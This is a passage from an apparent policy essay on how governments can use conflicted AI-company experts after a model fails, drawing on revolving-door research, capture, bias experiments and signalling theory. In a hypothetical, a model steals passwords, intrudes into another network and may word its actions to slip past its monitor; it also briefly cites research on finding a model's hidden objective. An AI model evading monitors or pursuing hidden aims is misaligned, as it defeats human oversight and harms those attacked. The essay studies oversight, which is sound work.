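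In version B she may hope that X will rehire her. Suppose a job at X would be worth $1 million more to her than the alternatives, and she thinks a harsh finding would cut her chance of getting it from 40 to 20 per cent. The finding would then cost her $200,000 on average, as much as she would have lost from a 10 per cent fall in the $2 million of shares she has just sold.

Such hopes are realistic, because frontier developers hire many former officials. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, oversaw its agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Digital Watch, *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*). She later joined Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). OpenAI hired former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he left the Pentagon (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires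 ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*). The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such moves, counted more than 100 senior Biden officials who had gone into the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic (*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, 2026). These moves do not show that anyone did a company a favour while in office.

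Friendships and marriages also connect people across the field. Paul Christiano, the CAISI safety researcher, once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. The US impartiality regulation covers the employer of an official's spouse as well as the official's own former employer.

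An expert may also have promised not to criticise her old company. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which they were not allowed to mention, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

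If the engineer had signed such an agreement and still held her shares, a harsh report could put the whole $2 million at risk, far more than she would be likely to lose from a fall in the share price. Selling the shares would remove that threat, but X might still be able to sue her. Courts often refuse to enforce such promises against people who report crimes to the authorities, but a model's failure may not involve a crime. Her colleagues might also mistake her silence for reassurance if they did not know about the agreement. Before she starts, officials should ask what she has signed and get X to release her in writing.

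Former employees who left after a dispute may be too eager to find fault. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 after a long disagreement with its leaders over priorities. Fortune (2024) reported that he accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. If officials asked him to examine a failing OpenAI model, a finding of negligence would support his accusation and help his new employer. But he might also be right, and someone who already suspects where a company neglected safety may find the fault sooner.

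### What officials do before they move to industry

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann tested whether US patent examiners favour the firms that later hire them. Many examiners leave to work for law firms that file patent applications. They found that examiners approved applications from their future employers over 10% more often than other applications.

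The leniency was strongest in years when the firms were hiring, and it extended to other firms where the examiner might have wanted to work. Both results count against the possibility that the firms simply hired examiners who already thought their applications were good. The patents granted were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found a similar pattern among credit analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated (*Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, 2016). For each company, they compared the analyst's rating with another agency's, before and after the analyst became likely to move. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not those of the other companies they covered. The inflation averaged a fraction of a notch. A notch is one step on the rating scale,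 such as from BBB to BBB+.

By contrast, SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively than those who didn't. Ed deHaan and colleagues found this in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) by tracing the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. The result fits the idea that the lawyers were showing future employers how good they were. However, the study also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

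### Why the results differ

Tabakovic and Wollmann, like Cornaggia and her colleagues, looked at how a person treated one future employer compared with everybody else, while DeHaan and colleagues compared lawyers who left for industry with lawyers who did not. Both results could therefore be true of the same official, who might be strict in general but lenient towards one company.

Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts at the rating agency Moody's in *The Job Rating Game* (2020). She found that those who later joined investment banks were generally more accurate than their colleagues, but not on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten.

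The future employer's interests also matter. A law firm that files patents gains directly when an examiner approves one. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how the SEC wins, and tough enforcement brings the firm clients. Court results are also public, so a lawyer can build a reputation on them, while few people look closely at a single patent decision.

The SEC study is also limited to cases the agency took to court. If a lawyer dropped an investigation early as a favour to a future employer's client, the case would not appear in the data.

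| | Patent examiner | SEC lawyer | Engineer examining X's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely next employer | Law firm that files patents | Law firm that defends companies | X or another developer |
| Would leniency help that employer? | Yes | Only if it is defending the case | Yes for X, but a rival might gain from severity |
| Can outsiders judge the work? | Seldom | Largely, from court results | Perhaps only after a later inquiry |

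The engineer in version A most resembles the credit analysts, because she would be judging the company she expects to work for next. In version B her incentives depend on her plans. If she wants to return to X, she has a reason to be lenient. If she would rather join a university or a testing organisation, a rigorous public report would help her more. An offer from one of X's competitors could push her to be harsh.

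### From a career to a crisis of weeks

None of these studies covers an emergency, and their estimates don't show how often a surge expert would give biased advice. Patent examiners make hundreds of decisions, so researchers can detect even a small average bias. The engineer might make one important decision, and nobody could tell from that alone whether her career had affected it.

A short assignment may make favours less likely from officials who have never worked in industry, because they have less time to build a relationship with a company. But surge experts from developers already have that relationship. Version A's engineer also knows that she will be back at X within months, while a patent examiner may only hope for an offer years later.

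Secrecy probably makes the engineer more tempted to be lenient toward X. If the team's analysis stays classified, she can't use it to impress other employers, but X may still learn what she recommended. If the government promised to publish her technical reasoning later, with dangerous details removed, she would have more reason to be careful, and other experts could check it for mistakes.

### Collin Burns and the exclusion of alumni

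A simple rule would exclude everyone who has worked for a frontier developer. Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and, more recently, at Anthropic, was removed in April 2026 after four days as CAISI's director. His removal gives some idea of what governments might lose under such a rule.

According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

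The Commerce Department gave a different account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, while Burns was still in the hiring process. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Goldman reported that unnamed officials also told reporters nobody had told them of Burns's appointment.

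The two accounts are compatible, since the department did not explain why it had changed direction. The Post's account gives a plausible reason, but it does not show whether officials feared that Burns would favour Anthropic or simply disliked the company. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked for the specific justification. The administration probably had no general rule against alumni of AI developers, because it kept Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and served on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

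There was still a reasonable case against appointing Burns. If he had left Anthropic within the past year, he would normally have had to stay out of decisions about the company. Yet Anthropic's new Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, was one of CAISI's most urgent concerns. His deputies could have handled it, but they would have been judging their director's former employer.

His presence might also have made CAISI's findings less credible. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the Commerce Department later imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models and lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Critics would have had more reason to doubt that assessment if a former Anthropic researcher had been running CAISI.

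These objections apply to a director with recent ties to one company, but they do not justify excluding every former employee from every job. Such a rule would have kept Christiano out of government in 2024, three years after he left OpenAI, and prevented Jade Leung from serving as UK AISI's chief technology officer. In an emergency, it would also exclude the engineer in version B.

If governments applied the rule consistently, they would also lose some outside evaluators. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. METR, an evaluation group that began there, published the first independent findings about OpenAI's hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face in August 2026, according to Financial News. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

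Excluding former employees of frontier developers would also not address loyalty to future employers. The rule would not have affected Kelly, who came from the White House. Fall had not worked at a frontier developer either, but his expertise was in running scientific organisations rather than training frontier models. And if officials remove people for having worked at a company the administration dislikes, other specialists may hesitate to leave a well-paid job for a government post they could lose within days.

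### Paul Christiano and the limits of recusal

A second simple rule would be to appoint former employees of AI developers and rely on them to recuse themselves. Christiano's case shows how much of an expert's work recusal can rule out. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business.

Press reports differed on Paul Christiano's government job. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his work at CAISI in the past tense, while Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but still advised another Commerce Department office. The best evidence of his position at the time is the announcement by the OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him and described him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* gives an older title, head of AI safety, from when CAISI was the AI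 Safety Institute and his job included designing and running tests of frontier models.

According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation announcement, Christiano will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations", which includes evaluations of other companies' models. The Financial News account mentioned only a recusal from government work related to OpenAI.

The law requires some of this recusal. Section 208 treats an organisation's financial interests as an official's own if he serves as one of its directors, and the foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI's business. Staying out of all evaluations also makes sense, because a finding against Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI, but it keeps him away from the work the government most needed him to do.

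If an OpenAI model failed dangerously, Christiano could not help the government examine it. But he would sit on the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which can halt a model's release and require the company to reduce risks. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested release delays twice. Officials might therefore have to question their own adviser as a representative of the responsible developer. If the model were Anthropic's, he could perhaps explain general principles, but the ban on evaluations would probably keep him from examining it.

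He may still have been right to join the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices. He may well prevent more harm at OpenAI than he could as one adviser at a small agency, but the move makes him much less useful to the government in an emergency.

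Recusal also covers only the official's government work after the conflict arises, so it can't correct earlier advice that the hope of being hired may have influenced. Section 208 applies once an official starts negotiating for a job, but she can hope for an offer long before that. Christiano would also still know how CAISI tests models after recusing himself, and that knowledge could help OpenAI build safer systems or prepare for a particular test.

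In ordinary times, the government loses less expertise under recusal than under the other rule, because recusal means Christiano could work for the government for more than two years before joining OpenAI's board. In an emergency involving an alumnus's former employer, the two rules have almost the same result, because neither lets the alumnus examine the failing model.

Officials could instead set restrictions based on each expert's ties to the developer and the task involved. A researcher who left X five years ago and wants to teach could examine its model with few restrictions. Once the engineer in version B had sold her shares, the agency might let her trace the fault but not judge its severity. It could also require her to agree not to work for X or its direct competitors for a year afterwards. That might rule out most of the jobs she is best qualified for, so the government might have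 to pay her for part of that year.

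## How building a model shapes an expert's judgement of it

Even if the engineer sold her shares in X and ruled out ever working there again, she could still misjudge its model because of habits of thought she learned there. If she built part of the model herself, she would also be judging her own decisions.

### Capture without a reward

Officials can absorb an industry's outlook without ever working in it. Willem Buiter, a former Bank of England policymaker, called this cognitive regulatory capture in *Central banks and financial crises* (2008), and used it to help explain the US Federal Reserve's response to the financial panic that began in 2007. He thought Fed officials had taken on the banks' aims and view of reality "as if by osmosis". He told the Fed's annual symposium that the Fed "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears" (Fraher and Lanman, *The Fed's Fatal Attraction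 with Wall Street Is a Source of Policy Error*, 2008). Alan Blinder, a former Fed vice-chairman, defended the Fed at the same meeting, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008).

James Kwak (2014) described in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* how officials might come to think this way. He called this cultural capture because the influence works through shared but unstated ideas about the world. He argued that officials more readily accept a position from people they see as members of their own group (identity), people with more wealth, learning or prestige (status), and people they know socially (relationships).

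Kwak illustrated identity with a story from 2010, when staff from a new consumer-protection agency visited a large financial company. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the bank regulator. As for status, regulators who could not follow the mathematics of new risk models had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a theory that famous economists supported. Officials might face a similar choice if a celebrated researcher at X told them that a fault was trivial. Relationships mattered at the Minerals Management Service, the agency that had so few people overseeing BP's well. One employee in Louisiana said almost all its inspectors there had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and some had lifelong friends in the industry.

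A ban on taking a job at the company would remove an official's career incentives, but a captured official would still sincerely believe that a lenient finding was correct. Career incentives and capture are hard to separate in studies of officials' later careers, because people who hope to join a company often also spend time with its staff.

Kwak accepted that researchers can rarely prove that cultural capture decided a policy, since people's beliefs always have several possible causes. Bank regulators, for example, may simply have found the case for free markets persuasive. He conceded the point again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), noting how hard it is to find data on the social ties involved.

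### What happens when people take a side

Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random. In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students papers from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each student played either the motorcyclist or the driver and guessed how much a judge had awarded. The actual award was $30,560. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed, on average, $14,527 more than those playing the driver, as Stark and Milyavsky recount in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (2019).

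*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) reports an experiment in which some students learned their side before reading the case file, while others learned it only after reading the file and writing down their estimates. The students then tried to negotiate a settlement in pairs. Of the pairs who had known their side from the start, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. In *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, David Autor (2006) describes the hypothesis behind the design, which is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

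The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019). They considered the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis that the timing made no difference.

Other experiments give stronger evidence that taking a side affects judgement. Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who argued a mock Supreme Court case, most of them within 40 minutes of learning their role, in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. Afterwards, half of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had represented the defendant and 40 per cent of those who had played judges. Spamann points out that the gap of 30 percentage points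 between the two sides is consistent with 70 per cent of the students being unbiased. Some engineers may likewise judge their own work fairly, but officials would have trouble telling which ones.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

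The researchers then recruited 112 students and members of the public to find out what people privately believed. Half of the participants advised a buyer or a seller on the value of a company. Each adviser then gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to $14 million, the value set by eight accounting and finance professors. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers probably believed their private valuations, because a biased answer could not help their clients and could lose them the bonus.

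The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. The bias also appeared among advisers who earned a flat fee, and paying them according to the client's success did not significantly increase it. In a third experiment, advisers who chatted with their clients beforehand were no more biased than those who had not. But the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of money or friendship.

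Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues also found, in two later experiments with 331 participants, that a client's interests can affect valuations (*Are Business Valuators Biased?*). Experience may not protect people much. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of 2,000 civil trials in California in which lawyers with more years of practice were no less likely to misjudge settlement offers.

None of these people had built what they were judging. *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (Schoorman, 1988) examined a closer case, the ratings that supervisors gave 354 clerical employees. Compared with supervisors who had played no part in hiring an employee, those who had helped and agreed with the choice gave higher ratings, and those who had opposed it gave lower ones. Schoorman did not assign supervisors at random, so some may have rated their choices highly because they had chosen well. But his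 results suggest that an engineer might overrate a safeguard she designed and underrate one that her employer adopted over her objections.

### The engineer and the safeguard that failed

Suppose the engineer designed X's monitor, a second model that checks the main model's planned actions and blocks dangerous ones. While working for a customer, the main model stole passwords and broke into another company's network, and the monitor did not stop it.

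An expert who helped build the model will probably think first of failures she has seen before, such as a customer choosing the wrong settings or an update disconnecting the monitor. A less familiar possibility is that the main model has learned to describe its actions in words that the monitor lets through, which would mean the design itself is at fault.

Suppose the engineer gives a design fault a 10 per cent chance, while an outside evaluator gives it 40 per cent. They then find a log entry that is three times as likely if the design is at fault as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her estimate should rise to 25 per cent and the evaluator's to 67 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, but only the evaluator now thinks a design fault is more likely than not. The engineer would need two more independent clues of the same strength to agree.

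Her experience also affects what she considers normal. If the monitor missed one in 200 dangerous actions during testing and X accepted that rate, she may pass over similar misses in the logs. Yet if the main model now attempts 1,000 dangerous actions a day, about five will get through.

Finally, she may stop looking too soon. Suppose she corrects a wrong setting, reruns X's tests, and the monitor passes. If she wrote those tests, they may rest on the same mistaken assumption as the monitor. An engineer who had always disliked the design could make the opposite mistake of blaming it without checking the settings.

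Her familiarity with the system also makes her useful. If nine in ten earlier failures came from settings and updates, her 10 per cent is a sensible starting point and the evaluator may waste hours. She may notice a missing log entry, which someone new to the system could not do. However, X's records include only the failures X recognised. If the main model has been getting past the monitor undetected for months, those incidents are not in the records, and her 10 per cent is too low.

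### The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, grew used to a dangerous fault and later tried to stop a launch because of it. Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. From 1981, engineers found such damage after some flights. Each time, Thiokol and NASA studied it, decided the remaining safety margin was acceptable and kept flying.

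In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a group gradually comes to accept results it would once have treated as warnings. Vaughan argued that the people involved in the launch decision had mostly followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable.

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying the launch of the shuttle Challenger because freezing weather was forecast. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged them on a conference call. During a break in the call, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and the company withdrew its objection. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, had argued against the launch until their managers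 stopped listening. Challenger launched the next morning, a joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

Boisjoly and Thompson worked for Thiokol, the company responsible for the joint, and knew the joint well, and they were right. If NASA had made it a rule to ignore contractors' engineers, it would have ignored its best warning. Vaughan's explanation probably does not account for the whole decision to launch, because the presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

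The engineers' case also looked weaker than it was. They had focused on flights with damaged rings, and because one of those was in warm weather, temperature did not seem to explain the damage. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Someone who knew little about rockets could have asked to see the data on flights without damage.

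### Research on capture in AI policy

Researchers have studied capture in AI policy mainly by asking people about it. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, nine described companies managing the information policymakers receive, and seven described cultural capture through status. These figures show which kinds of influence the experts noticed, but they don't measure how much each kind changed policy.

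In 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, examined how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models was drafted. They reported in *Coded for Privileged Access* that developers had their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while civil society groups had less access. Such meetings give companies a chance to build the relationships that Kwak described. But drafters need to learn from developers what is technically possible, and unequal access does not prove that the experts adopted the companies' assumptions.

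Because CAISI no longer publishes its research, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the staff who tested Anthropic's safeguards questioned the company's assumptions or shared them.

Neither the interviews nor the campaigners' report tested whether a developer's experts diagnose failures differently from outside engineers. Researchers could test this by planting a fault in a model and comparing how its builders and outside engineers investigate it.

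### Remedies that rely on the expert's self-control

The easiest remedy is for the engineer to tell her colleagues that she designed the monitor. But disclosure can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) describes an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and $24 when participants knew about it. Participants did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

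Those advisers made money by misleading strangers, whereas the engineer may be trying to help. Sunita Sah later found that disclosure can make advice less biased when it reminds professionals of their duty to put clients first. Officials still need to know about the engineer's role so that they can choose someone else to check her work, but they should not expect the disclosure itself to correct her judgement.

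Asking an expert to be objective would probably do little. Spamann reminded some students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect on their bias. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reported that people who had learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2012), Engel and Glockner offered students €100 for an accurate prediction, but this did not reduce the bias either.

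Written exercises have worked better. Babcock and colleagues asked some of the MBA students in their study to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the judge's award. The average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. Stark and Milyavsky tried a similar exercise with 468 law students. It reduced bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of what would be fair. They also note that other researchers found no benefit when practising lawyers tried it on real cases, perhaps because the lawyers cared more about the outcome. The engineer's position is closer to that of the practising lawyers than to that of the students.

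Before opening the logs, the engineer could write down how the monitor's design might have failed, how likely she thinks each explanation is, and what evidence would change her mind. She could also list the tests the monitor must pass before she would call it fixed. This is worth trying because it takes only a few minutes and, even if it did not make her less biased, it would let her colleagues see whether she later lowered her standards.

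### Remedies that involve other people

The 1995 experiment suggests giving people the evidence before they take a side. It is too late to do that for the engineer, who helped build the monitor, but officials could have government analysts read the logs and record their own explanations before hearing from her or X. Given the weak replication, this might help only a little. Moore and colleagues also had some auditors work out the right accounting themselves before judging the company's version and others do so afterward, and the order made no significant difference.

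A second team could investigate separately. It should not see the engineer's diagnosis before reaching its own, because Broekema and colleagues found that an initial figure can pull later valuations towards it. It also should not consist only of X's alumni, who may share her assumptions. Some evidence suggests that people can find what is wrong with a model they did not build. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had neither, failed. A government that kept such a team on call would not have to assemble one during a crisis.

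Outsiders could also set the questions. If officials ask the engineer why the monitor failed, she decides which explanations to consider. They could instead ask her for every dangerous action the monitor allowed and a random sample of the actions it approved. Another evaluator could then look for a pattern, as the commission did with the shuttle flights. Officials may not know which records to ask for, so the engineer can tell them what records X keeps. Someone else should then choose which ones to examine and decide when to stop looking.

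## How much a biased expert's advice is still worth

Officials who know that the engineer is biased can still learn from her. Economists have worked out that the amount a listener can learn from an adviser who would like to mislead them depends mainly on how far apart their aims are and on whether the listener can check the advice.

### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard theory. To apply it to the engineer, suppose the severity of X's failure is a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely beforehand. Only the engineer knows the number. The official wants an accurate estimate, and the harm from an error grows with its square, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The engineer wants the estimate to fall below the truth by a fixed amount, b, but not much further,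 because she also doesn't want to leave a catastrophic fault in place. The official knows b but can't check what she says, and she faces no penalty for lying.

Under these conditions the expert can't credibly report an exact figure. Suppose her bias, b, is 0.05 and the true severity is 0.60, so she wants the official to estimate 0.55. If the official believed her figures, she would say 0.55. An official who expected this would add 0.05, so she would say 0.50, and the official would then add more, until the official could learn nothing from her figures.

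The expert can credibly report a broad range, because a false answer would then move the estimate further than she wants. Suppose she may say only "low" (0 to 0.53), "medium" (0.53 to 0.87) or "high" (0.87 to 1), and the official takes the midpoint of the range she names. If the true severity is 0.60, she wants the official to estimate 0.55. Saying "medium" leads to an estimate of 0.70, which is 0.15 too high for her, while "low" leads to 0.27, which is 0.28 too low, so she truthfully says "medium".

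When the severity lies on the boundary between two ranges, both answers must suit the expert equally well, or she would lie about severities close to it. Each range must therefore be 4b wider than the one above it. If the top range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Because w must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. When b is 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so she can use at most three.

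Without advice, the official's best guess is 0.5, and the average squared error, or variance, is 1/12. *Module 4*, a lecture on the theory by Jiang (2025), gives the error with N ranges as 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. For three ranges and a b of 0.05, the error is 0.016, which is 81 per cent less than without advice. The table gives the same calculation for larger values of b.

| Shift she wants (b) | Ranges she can credibly report | Uncertainty her advice removes | Uncertainty removed if she sets the estimate herself |
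|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–0.53, 0.53–0.87, 0.87–1 | 81% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0–0.7, 0.7–1 | 63% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0–0.9, 0.9–1 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.25 | None | 0% | 38% |

The third column assumes that the official and the expert settle on the most informative ranges available. The official could instead ignore the expert, who would then have no reason to say anything useful. But Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, points out that both sides prefer more informative advice in this version of the theory. An official who allows for the expert's bias is right on average, so the bias makes the estimates less accurate without making them lower.

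Her warnings are worth more than her reassurances. When b is 0.2, "high" means a severity above 0.9, while "low" could mean anything from 0 to 0.9. Jiang describes a related result from Morgan and Stocken's study of share analysts who might have a reason to talk up a company. Investors can believe such an analyst's bad news but not the good news. Officials who don't know whether the engineer still feels loyal to X are in a similar position. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were warning against their employer's interest, which was a reason to take them seriously.

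The last column of the table shows what would happen if the official promised to adopt whatever figure she chose. She would choose a figure b below the truth, or 0 if the truth was lower than b. For every value of b in the table, this works better than asking for her advice, because she no longer expects the official to correct for her bias. But if b were 0.4, her figure would on average be worse than the official's uninformed guess of 0.5, and officials can seldom be sure that b is small.

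### What b depends on

In the engineer's case, b depends on how much she would lose from a harsh finding and how much she cares about accuracy. Suppose she wants to minimise w(y − s)² + cy, where s is the true severity, y is the official's estimate, w is the weight she puts on accuracy and c is her loss from each one-unit increase in y. She would prefer an estimate of s − c/(2w), so b equals c/(2w). If her shares were her only reason to want a low estimate, halving her shareholding would halve b.

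Selling only some of her shares could therefore help a great deal. If her $2 million stake gave her a b of 0.2, selling three-quarters of it would reduce b to 0.05, and her advice would remove 81 per cent of the uncertainty instead of 27 per cent. The sale would not change her position under US law, because the remaining $500,000 is far above the $15,000 exemption.

Nobody can measure b this precisely. The mathematics is sound, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair part of the original proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) sums up 25 years of laboratory tests, including one by Cai and Wang (2006). Participants passed on less information as their interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but they revealed more than it predicts, and they added something to the true number instead of reporting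 ranges.

An expert's advice is more useful when officials know the size of her bias. If an engineer always subtracts 0.2 from the true figure, an official who knows this can recover the truth by adding it back. But if she is equally likely to subtract nothing or 0.2, taking her figures at face value would remove about 76 per cent of the uncertainty, and adding 0.1 every time would remove about 88 per cent. To remove the rest, the official would have to find out which kind of adviser she is. An unpredictable bias can do more damage than a larger one that never varies, as Michael Davis's comparison with a faulty scale implies.

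A surge expert who has never advised a government may well behave like the laboratory participants, but a company that regularly negotiates with regulators and has lawyers review every answer probably behaves more as the theory predicts.

### Asking a second expert

Asking a second expert may not correct the engineer's bias. *A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) studies two experts who both know the truth and speak one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. For example, if X's representative speaks after the engineer and wants an even lower estimate of the severity than she does, he has no reason to correct her when she understates it.

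Experts with opposite biases can keep each other honest. Suppose the second expert works for a rival developer and wants the estimate to be 0.05 too high. The officials use the engineer's figure unless the second expert proposes one at least 0.10 higher, in which case they use the second expert's figure.

- If the truth is 0.60 and she says 0.60, he would like 0.65. Raising the estimate to 0.70 would overshoot by as much as 0.60 falls short, so he gains nothing by objecting.
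- If the truth is 0.64 and she says 0.60, he would like 0.69. He proposes 0.70 and the officials accept it. She would have done better to say 0.64.

The rule fails near the top of the scale. If the engineer says 0.95, a figure 0.10 higher would be off the scale. Krishna and Morgan found that a single round of advice never reveals everything the experts know, but that consulting two experts with opposite biases is always better than consulting one. They also found that letting the first expert reply to the second can lead to full disclosure.

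The result depends on both experts knowing the truth, and a rival's engineer has usually never seen the inside of X's model. Developers do sometimes assess one another's systems, as Amazon did when it reported on an Anthropic model, but an engineer who is guessing can't reliably tell when X's expert is slanting the facts.

The result about experts with the same bias also has exceptions. Wolitzky describes a method that works in theory even when both experts share a bias. Officials question them separately and, if their answers differ, do something both would hate, such as shutting down all of X's models. Each expert then has a reason to tell the truth if she expects the other to. However, two former colleagues could agree on a low figure beforehand, and honest experts often disagree, which would trigger the penalty. A more practical reason to consult two people from X is that they may know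 different things, for example if one designed the monitor and the other kept its logs.

### Evidence that officials can check

The results change when an expert can hide evidence but can't falsify it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume the worst, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

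Suppose X has a test result that rates its model's fault from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe), and officials know the result exists. If they treated silence as an average result of 3, X would publish a 1 or a 2. Silence would then mean 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4, so X would also publish a 3. That would leave only 4 and 5, and X would publish a 4 so that officials didn't suspect a 5. Officials could therefore treat silence as a 5.

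The same reasoning applies to vague answers. In Milgrom's example, a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that the product doesn't exceed it by much. If X reports that its monitor blocked "at least 95 per cent" of dangerous actions, officials should assume it blocked 95 per cent.

All this depends on officials knowing what evidence X has. Suppose there is an even chance that X never recorded the relevant log, and officials can't find out whether it did. Severity again runs from 0 to 1, and X wants the lowest possible estimate. X does best by releasing the log if it shows a severity below about 0.59 and otherwise saying that there is no log. When X says there is no log, officials who reason correctly will estimate the severity at about 0.59, even if X is hiding a log that shows 0.95.

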